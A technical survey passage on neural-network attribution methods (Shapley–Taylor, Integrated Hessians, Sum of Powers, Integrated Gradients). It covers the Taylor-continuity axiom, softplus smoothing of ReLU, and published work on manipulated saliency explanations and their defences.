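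The Shapley–Taylor index is named for a link to Taylor series that does not require a smooth network. If each feature i is present independently with probability pᵢ, the average output is a polynomial in these probabilities, called the multilinear extension. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the Taylor series of this polynomial, with a remainder term, gives the index. For max at (1, 1), the polynomial is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, which is differentiable everywhere, unlike max itself.

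The index can also average the output over random values of the absent features instead of using a fixed baseline. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), the dummy axiom then holds if these values come from the features' marginal distribution, but not if they come from the distribution conditional on the features that are present.

These indices work on ReLU networks unchanged because they use only the network's outputs when each feature is set to either its baseline or its input value. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), x1·x2 and x1^100·x2 have the same four values, so they receive the same interactions. The number of evaluations needed for exact computation grows exponentially with n. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling random orders of the features, and in their applications they first select a few features with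 high attributions.

### Rules for monomials

Gradient-based methods can distinguish between the features of a monomial. For example, x1^100·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2) has output 2^101. The Shapley value gives half of this to each feature. IG divides a monomial in proportion to its exponents, so x1 receives 100/101 and x2 receives 1/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the IG split much more equitable. The equal split can also be justified, because setting either feature to zero makes the output zero.

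Let mᵢ be the exponent of feature i and M the sum of all exponents. IH applies IG's rule twice, which gives feature i a share of mᵢ²/M² as its main effect and the pair i and j a share of 2·mᵢ·mⱼ/M². The factor 2 appears because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add the two equal cross terms. For x1^100·x2, IH assigns 98.0% of the output to the main effect of x1 and 2.0% to the interaction, even though x1 has no effect when x2 is zero.

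According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, the method's weakness is that it passes part of a pair's synergy to single features, which violates the baseline test. Their augmented version first gives each feature and each pair its own synergy, then applies IH to what remains. With two features nothing remains, so the augmented method returns the synergies, but with three or more it still passes part of the synergies of larger groups to single features.

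They also propose Sum of Powers, which passes synergies of more than k features only to sets of exactly k. If a monomial contains s features and s is greater than k, a set T of k of them receives the share

(Σ_{i∈T} mᵢ / M) / C(s−1, k−1)

For a pair of features i and j, Sum of Powers measures how the IG attribution to i changes when j switches from its baseline value to its input value. It averages this change over random orders of the other features, then adds the same quantity with i and j exchanged. The method therefore needs only first derivatives.

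The table compares the methods for k = 2 on a monomial and a ReLU function. Both functions equal 1 at the input (1, 1, 1), and both are 0 unless all three features change from the baseline (0, 0, 0). Pairs appear in the order {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}. The values for the ReLU function come from unpublished hand calculations, and those for IH are limits obtained by replacing ReLU with softplus.

| Method | x1²·x2·x3: features | x1²·x2·x3: pairs | ReLU(2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 3): features | ReLU(2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 3): pairs |
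|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/4, 1/16, 1/16 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.284, 0.088, 0.088 | 0.216, 0.216, 0.108 |
| Sum of Powers | 0, 0, 0 | 3/8, 3/8, 1/4 | 0, 0, 0 | 3/8, 3/8, 1/4 |

IH assigns 46% of the ReLU function's output to single features, even though none of them has any effect alone. Sum of Powers avoids this and still reflects the larger weight on x1. However, computing it exactly requires IG attributions for exponentially many combinations of input and baseline values.

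Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest using methods like Sum of Powers or Shapley–Taylor to find strong interactions of one chosen size, and recursive methods like IH to cover all sizes up to k.

### What carries over to ReLU and max

*Distributing Synergy Functions* proves its results on gradient-based methods only for analytic functions. It addresses networks with ReLU or max only by noting that softplus and a smooth version of max can approximate them to arbitrary precision. This is true of the outputs, but the paper does not prove that the interactions also converge, so anyone who applies the methods to a ReLU network in this way has to assume that they do.

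An unpublished analysis suggests that the assumption holds better for some methods than for others. Synergies are sums of at most 2^|S| outputs, so they converge at every input, including ties. For max at (1, 1), the pair's synergy after softplus replacement approaches −1 as β increases, from −0.861 at β = 10 to −0.986 at β = 100.

Sum of Powers combines IG attributions at finitely many inputs. The convergence result for IG (Corollary 14 of the 2025 paper) applies to each of these attributions if none of the paths produces a tie. For piecewise linear networks, this condition holds for almost all inputs.

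Augmented IH still depends on second derivatives when there are more than two features. For max(x1, x2, x3) at (1, 1, 1), its value for each pair grows roughly as 0.07·β, while the Sum of Powers value for each pair converges to −2/3.

### The Taylor-continuity axiom

If an attribution method is linear, its rule for monomials determines its attributions for every polynomial. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend this to any analytic function F using T_l, its Taylor polynomial of order l around the baseline. Their axiom requires the attributions of T_l to converge to those of F as l grows. In Theorem 12 of their 2025 paper, they state that IG is the only method on analytic functions that satisfies this axiom and divides each monomial among its variables in proportion to their exponents.

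Theorem 12 omits linearity, although the paper's summary table lists it. Linearity is necessary because without it, a method could use IG for single monomials and the Shapley value for all other functions.

A more serious problem, identified in an unpublished analysis of the axiom, is that IG itself does not satisfy it. A function can be analytic at every real number and still have a Taylor series that converges only near its centre. Softplus, for example, contains the logarithm of 1 + exp(βz). Since 1 + exp(βz) is zero at the complex numbers z = ±iπ/β, the Taylor series of softplus around zero diverges for every real z with |z| > π/β.

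For max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0), the softplus version is s_β(x1 − x2) + x2. At the input (1, 0.5) with β = 10, the argument of softplus is 0.5, which exceeds π/10 ≈ 0.314. IG attributes 0.863 to x1 for the softplus network, and the table shows its attributions to x1 for the Taylor polynomials.

| Order of the Taylor polynomial | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG attribution to x1 | 1.125 | 0.474 | 1.559 | −0.500 | 3.672 | −5.133 |

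No other complete method can avoid this problem, because its attributions for T_l must sum to the change in T_l between baseline and input, which diverges if T_l diverges at the input. Completeness and the Taylor axiom therefore contradict each other on the class of all analytic functions. The same objection applies to the 2023 paper's uniqueness results for IG, augmented IH and Sum of Powers.

Moving the baseline away from the kink does not guarantee convergence. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with baseline (0, 0), the argument of softplus is −1 at the baseline, and the series converges within a distance of √(1 + π²/β²) from that value. At the input (1, 1) the argument is 1, which is a distance of 2 away, so the series diverges for every β above about 1.81.

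The definitions in the two papers do not exclude these functions. The 2025 paper allows all real-analytic functions on the box of possible inputs, and its own approximation of ReLU networks relies on softplus networks being analytic. The 2023 paper uses the same class but adds that every function has a convergent Taylor expansion around the baseline, which is guaranteed only near the baseline. Treating convergence as an extra condition would exclude sharp softplus networks and some of the paper's own examples. For sigmoid(x1 + x2) with baseline (0, 0), the series diverges once x1 + x2 exceeds π. GELU would not be excluded, because its Taylor series converges everywhere.

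In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) express fourteen attribution methods as different ways of dividing Taylor terms. They note that the expansion does not apply to ReLU networks and use softplus networks for insight instead. They show that the Taylor terms involving exactly the features in S add up to the Harsanyi dividend, the game-theoretic name for the synergy of S at a given input. Here too, the terms have a sum only if their series converges. For the softplus version of max with β = 10, at (1, 0.5), the synergy of x1 alone is 0.931, but the series of Taylor terms in x1 alone diverges.

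### A repair with other polynomials

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify their axiom by claiming that all derivatives of the Taylor polynomials converge uniformly to those of F. Other polynomials, such as Bernstein polynomials, do have this property for every analytic function on a box. Bernstein polynomials are weighted averages of the function's values on a grid. For the softplus version of max at (1, 0.5), a Bernstein polynomial in x1 − x2 on the interval from −1 to 1 gives x1 an attribution of about 0.841 at degree 100 and 0.860 at degree 1,000, slowly approaching the correct 0.863.

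The axiom can therefore require convergence for any sequence of polynomials whose derivatives of every order converge uniformly to those of F. IG satisfies this because its error for feature i is at most |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| times the largest error in the partial derivative with respect to xᵢ. Uniqueness follows as before because each polynomial is a finite sum of monomials around the baseline, so linearity and the monomial rule determine its attributions. The proof of Theorem 10 already uses polynomials that need not be Taylor polynomials.

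The repaired theorem covers softplus networks at every β, but still not ReLU networks. Polynomials have continuous slopes, which cannot converge uniformly to a slope that jumps. The method that moves credit from x2 to x1 at kinks therefore still satisfies every axiom of the repaired theorem.

Corollary 14 does not exclude this method either, because it concerns only IG. Turning the corollary into an axiom would exclude it. The axiom would require the attributions of the softplus network to converge to those of the ReLU network whenever the path satisfies the corollary's condition. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1), this requires attributions of (1/2, 1/2), which rules out the method's (0.7, 0.3).

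## How strongly to smooth: accuracy against stability

Replacing ReLU with softplus requires choosing the sharpness β. A large β keeps the softplus network close to the ReLU network, but its gradient still changes abruptly near the kinks. Reducing β enough gives similar inputs similar explanations, but these describe a function noticeably different from the ReLU network.

The table shows both effects for max(x1, x2), written as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, with baseline (0, 0). The inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) lie close together on opposite sides of the kink. The values come from unpublished hand calculations.

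| β | Error in the output at either input | IG for x1 at (1, 0.99) | IG for x1 at (0.99, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.512 | 0.483 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.620 | 0.376 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.931 | 0.069 |
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At β = 1, the two attributions are almost equal, but the softplus network outputs 1.688 instead of 1. At β = 1,000, the output is practically exact, but the attribution to x1 falls from 0.931 to 0.069 when the input moves by about 0.014.

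Softplus differs from ReLU by at most ln(2)/β, and its second derivative is at most β/4. The product of these two maximums is ln(2)/4, or about 0.173, for every β, so halving the maximum error doubles the maximum rate at which the slope can change. Smoothing the whole network with Gaussian noise involves the same trade-off. Myana and colleagues note that as the noise level σ approaches zero, the smoothed output converges uniformly to the original, but the bound on how fast the gradient changes grows like 1/σ.

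### Manipulated explanations

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, show how unstable the explanations of ReLU networks can be. They take an image, such as a photograph of a dog, and a target explanation map computed for another image, such as a cat. They then search for a barely visible change to the dog image that leaves the network's output the same but turns its explanation into the cat's. The search uses gradient descent to minimise

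‖h(x_adv) − h_target‖² + γ·‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

where x is the original image, x_adv the altered one, g the network's output, h the explanation map and γ a weight.

Gradient descent on this loss requires the derivative of the explanation, which involves the second derivative of ReLU. That second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus during the search, raising β from 10 to 100, and then test the altered image on the original ReLU network.

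They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including IG and layer-wise relevance propagation, using the image classifier VGG-16. The explanations of the altered images closely resembled the targets. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was on the order of 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures and on CIFAR-10.

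Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by the shape of the network's contours, the sets of inputs with equal output. The gradient is perpendicular to the contour, so it turns sharply wherever the contour bends sharply. For max(x1, x2), the contour through (1, 1) has a right-angled corner where the gradient switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Softplus rounds this corner. A short calculation gives a curvature of 0.71·β at the tightest point, so the bend has a radius of about 0.14 at β = 10 and 1.4 at β = 1.

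Their Theorem 1 turns this into a bound for softplus networks. If p and p₀ are nearby inputs with the same output, and n is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ β·C·d(p, p₀)

where d is the length of the shortest route from p₀ to p along the contour. The constant C contains products of the weight norms of all layers, divided by a lower limit on the length of the gradient. It can be very large in a deep network, and the route along the contour can be much longer than the straight distance. The theorem therefore explains why a smaller β helps, but it does not tell a user which β is small enough.

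As a defence, Dombrowski and colleagues compute explanations on a softplus network with β around 1. Lowering β brought the explanation of a manipulated image back towards that of the original image. They also attacked the smoothed explanations directly, at β = 0.8. These attacks reproduced the target explanation less well than attacks on the unsmoothed explanations, and the changes to the images were equally or slightly more visible. SmoothGrad, which averages the explanation over copies of the input with random noise, gave similar protection, but it needs one pass through the network for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50, whereas softplus replacement needs only one.

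The attack therefore uses softplus with a large β, and the defence uses it with a small one. The attack needs softplus to approximate ReLU closely, and β values from 10 to 100 did not achieve this for every network. DenseNet-121 needed a range of 30 to 300, because at smaller values the softplus explanation did not resemble that of the ReLU network. The defence relies on a large departure from ReLU. At β = 0.8, the output of softplus exceeds that of ReLU by as much as 0.87 at every unit, and these differences accumulate through the layers.

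Dombrowski and colleagues measure how much replacing the activation function with softplus changes gradient explanations, and find that the difference becomes small for large β. They do not report how much the replacement changes the network's output. *Explaining Explanations* cites them for the claim that softplus hardly affects outputs and first-order attributions, but their evidence supports only the part about attributions, and only for large β.

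Stability alone does not justify a small β. As β approaches zero, the slope of every softplus unit approaches a constant that depends on the weights but not on the input. The gradient is then the same for every image, so no attacker could change it, but it contains no information about the image.

### Softplus as an average over noise

The similarity between SmoothGrad and softplus replacement has an exact form for a single ReLU. The second derivative of softplus is never negative and has area 1, so it is a probability density. It belongs to the logistic distribution:

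p_β(ε) = β/(exp(βε/2) + exp(−βε/2))²

Averaging the slope of ReLU(z − ε) over this noise gives the probability that ε is smaller than z, which is 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), the slope of softplus. Averaging ReLU(z − ε) itself gives softplus. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.81/β, so β = 10 corresponds to shifting the argument of ReLU by about 0.18 in either direction.

Theorem 2 of Dombrowski and colleagues states that averaging the gradient of a unit ReLU(w·x) over logistic input noise gives the gradient of a softplus unit with sharpness β/‖w‖. The proof draws the noise independently for each feature and treats its component along w as logistic too, which is correct only if w involves a single feature. Otherwise the component is a weighted sum of independent logistic variables, which is not logistic, so the theorem holds exactly only if the noise is chosen to be logistic along w.

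Dombrowski and colleagues emphasise that the result does not extend to deep networks, although the two methods gave visually similar maps in their experiments. Even within one layer, input noise gives each unit a sharpness that depends on the length of its weight vector, whereas softplus replacement gives all units the same β. In deeper networks, the methods also average at different points. Input noise shifts all units together, and averaging happens only after the signal has passed through every layer. Softplus replacement averages at each ReLU separately and passes the averaged value on. For the nested network ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) + x2, symmetric input noise gives a slope of 1/2 in x1 where x1 = x2, while softplus replacement gives 1/3.

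### Training with softplus

If the network has softplus units from the start, a smooth explanation describes the network itself rather than a smoothed substitute. According to *Playing the network backward*, a 2022 follow-up by Dombrowski and others trains softplus networks from scratch to defend against manipulated explanations. They bound the size of the network's matrix of second derivatives, which limits how far a small change to the input can move the gradient.

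In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tested how training with softplus affects the graininess of explanations. They trained convolutional networks on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two resolutions of Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet), varying only β and using ten random starts for each dataset.

The "expected frequency" of an explanation map measures how grainy it is. A Fourier transform splits the map into patterns that vary at different rates from pixel to pixel, and the expected frequency is the average frequency of these patterns, weighted by their strength. Expected frequency rose with β on all four datasets, so sharper activations led to grainier gradients.

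These experiments do not establish how much training with softplus reduces accuracy. ReLU networks usually learned faster, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network when it reached a validation accuracy fixed for its dataset. This makes the explanations easier to compare, but it hides any difference in accuracy that longer training would reveal. Training with softplus also does not help someone who needs to explain an existing ReLU network.

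### Measuring the cost

For smoothing after training, Mehrpanah and colleagues define an "explanation gap" between a network f and the smoother surrogate f̃ that an explanation method implicitly uses:

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

The integral runs over the training data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero because it uses no surrogate. An unpublished hand calculation gives a gap of 0.386/β for a single ReLU replaced by softplus when z ranges over all real numbers. The gap halves when β doubles, as does the error in the output.

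The surrogate is implicit in most explanation methods, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the plain gradient and that of the method's map as a proxy for the gap. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. The first two networks classify Imagenette images, and the other two ImageNet images. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from a late layer of the network.

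| | Convolutional network with ReLU | Same design trained with softplus, β = 0.9 | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected frequency of the gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| Difference for SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Difference for IG | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Difference for DeepLIFT | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Difference for Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

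SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency of the ReLU network's explanations by about a quarter. It changes the softplus-trained network's explanations very little, because they contain few rapid variations to remove. The small values for ViT-B/16, a transformer with GELU activations, seem to come more from its architecture than from GELU. Mehrpanah and colleagues also compared transformers with ReLU and with GELU, and found that the activation function mattered less than the architecture.

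The stand-in misses some errors that the gap would reveal. Shifting or rotating a map does not change its expected frequency. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means an explanation could highlight the wrong part of an image and still have a difference of zero. A low value for IG also does not show that IG resembles the gradient pixel by pixel.

The table does not include softplus replacement in a trained ReLU network. The surrogate is known there, so anyone with access to the network could average the squared difference between the two gradients without the stand-in.

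An explanation that is further from the gradient is not necessarily less useful. *Playing the network backward* (May 2026) compares the plain gradient with SmoothGrad on ViT-B/16, using 50 noisy copies of each of 565 ImageNet images.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change of the explanation under small input changes (lower is better) | 1.290 | 0.597 |
| Network output while the top-ranked 20% of pixels are altered (lower is better) | 8.08 | 7.02 |
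| Seconds per image | 0.02 | 1.12 |

SmoothGrad's explanations were more stable, and altering the pixels they ranked highest reduced the output faster, probably because altering a pixel is a large change, while the gradient describes only very small ones. Averaging the gradient over a neighbourhood can better predict the effect of a large change, though it describes the network less accurately at the exact input. The experiment added noise to the inputs of a network that was already smooth, so it does not show that replacing ReLU with softplus would have the same benefit.

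*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of how researchers assess explanations, describes a proposal to evaluate a method along the whole curve from its most faithful explanation to its simplest. For softplus replacement, this means comparing several values of β instead of justifying only one.

### Softplus as a choice with an entropy bonus

Softplus also arises from an optimisation problem, which helps to explain its behaviour at ties. ReLU can be written as

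ReLU(z) = max of p·z over all p between 0 and 1

The best p is the slope of ReLU, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. At z = 0, every p gives the same result, which is why the slope there is undefined.

Entropy measures how undecided a choice is. For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H(p) = −p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

This is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and reaches its maximum of ln(2) at p = 1/2. Adding H(p)/β as a bonus changes the problem to maximising p·z + H(p)/β. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

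z = ln(p/(1 − p))/β, so p = 1/(1 + exp(−βz))

Every z, including z = 0, now has a single best p, which is the slope of softplus at z. Substituting this p into the formula gives softplus, ln(1 + exp(βz))/β. The largest possible bonus, ln(2)/β, equals the largest gap between softplus and ReLU.

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) instead uses the bonus p·(1 − p) and obtains another substitute for ReLU, "sparseplus", which equals (z + 1)²/4 between −1 and 1 and coincides with ReLU elsewhere. Its largest error is 1/4 and its largest second derivative is 1/2, so their product is 0.125, compared with 0.173 for softplus. An unpublished calculation shows that no function obtained by averaging ReLU over noise with mean zero can have a smaller product. But sparseplus is not analytic, because its second derivative jumps at −1 and 1. The convergence proof of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn relies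 on analytic functions, so it does not directly cover sparseplus.

### Networks as games

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025), in *ReLU and Softplus Neural Nets as Zero-Sum Turn-Based Games*, extend this reading from one unit to a whole network. Two players start at the output neuron and move back towards the input, and whatever one player receives, the other pays:

1. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops, which ends the game with no further payment, or continues.
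2. A player who continues receives the neuron's bias. The game then moves to a random neuron in the preceding layer, with probabilities proportional to the absolute weights.
3. If the weight is negative, the turn passes to the other player. All later payments are multiplied by the sum of the neuron's absolute weights.
4. If the game reaches input feature j, the player whose turn it is receives xⱼ.

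When both players choose optimally, the expected payment to the player who moves first equals the network's output. Each pair of optimal strategies corresponds to a linear region. At a kink, some player is indifferent between stopping and continuing.

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos then add an entropy bonus with weight 1/β to every decision. They prove that the value of this game is exactly the output of the softplus network. As β grows, this value approaches that of the original game.

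The game also lets us interpret the slopes of softplus at ties as probabilities. In the nested network ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) + x2 at (1, 1), the slopes of 1/2 and 2/3 are the probabilities that the player continues at the inner and the outer ReLU, respectively. The outer probability is higher because the entropy bonus for the inner decision makes continuing at the outer ReLU more attractive.

*Playing the network backward* uses a variant of this game to recover gradients. It counts how often the game reaches each feature on each player's turn, weighting each visit by the multipliers collected on the way. The difference between the two players' weighted counts is the gradient. For ReLU networks, the players stop whenever they are indifferent, which is equivalent to setting ReLU's slope at zero to 0. With the entropy bonus, the difference is exactly the gradient of the softplus network. Averaging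 these gradients along the path from baseline to input gives the softplus network's IG attributions. The theorem neither adds to nor reduces the error from replacing ReLU with softplus.

GELU does not fit this scheme. *Playing the network backward* shows that a bonus based on the normal distribution makes the best choice p = Φ(z), with the value z·Φ(z) + φ(z), where φ is the standard normal density. This value is ReLU averaged over Gaussian noise, and the game again recovers the exact gradient. GELU lacks the φ(z) term and equals z·Φ(z). *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) derives it by randomly multiplying the input by 1 or 0 and taking the average, so the randomness affects whether z passes but does not change z.

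No bonus can produce GELU. For each fixed p, the quantity to maximise is a straight line in z, and the maximum of straight lines is convex. GELU is not convex, because as z decreases from zero it falls to about −0.17 and then rises back towards zero. Using Φ(z) as its slope also gives wrong gradients, since the true slope is Φ(z) + z·φ(z). At z = −1, Φ(z) is 0.159, but the true slope is −0.083.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) leaves the network's output unchanged and softens ReLU's slope to Φ(z/τ) only when computing the explanation. The softened slopes are therefore not the derivatives of the function that produced the output. For ReLU(x1) with baseline 0, input 1 and τ = 0.1, integrating them gives an attribution of 0.96 instead of the 1 that completeness requires.

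### Checking a choice of β

The simplest check is to compare the outputs of the softplus and ReLU networks at both the baseline and the input. If the outputs differ greatly or the predicted class changes, the explanation describes a different function from the one the ReLU network computes.

IG satisfies completeness on the softplus network at every β, so a completeness check should compare the attributions with the change in the original network's output. With exact integration, the completeness error equals the difference between the softplus network's output errors at the input and at the baseline, and these can cancel. For max at (1, 0.99) with β = 100, the completeness error is only 0.004, although x1 receives an attribution of 0.620 instead of 1.

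Comparing attributions across several values of β can reveal what these sums don't show. The values should span a wide range because DenseNet-121 needed a sharper softplus than VGG-16, though larger values require more integration points. Rankings may stop changing as β increases before the attributions do. At (1, 0.99), x1 ranks above x2 at every β in the first table, while its attribution rises from 0.501 to 0.931. At (0.99, 1), the order is reversed at every β. It is therefore worth repeating the comparison for slightly altered inputs and reporting the gap between the attributions as well as their order.

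For IG, users can also compare the softplus attributions with those of the original ReLU network, which exist whenever there is no tie. Standard software offers no such reference for methods based on second derivatives, so users of those methods rely more on comparing results across several values of β.
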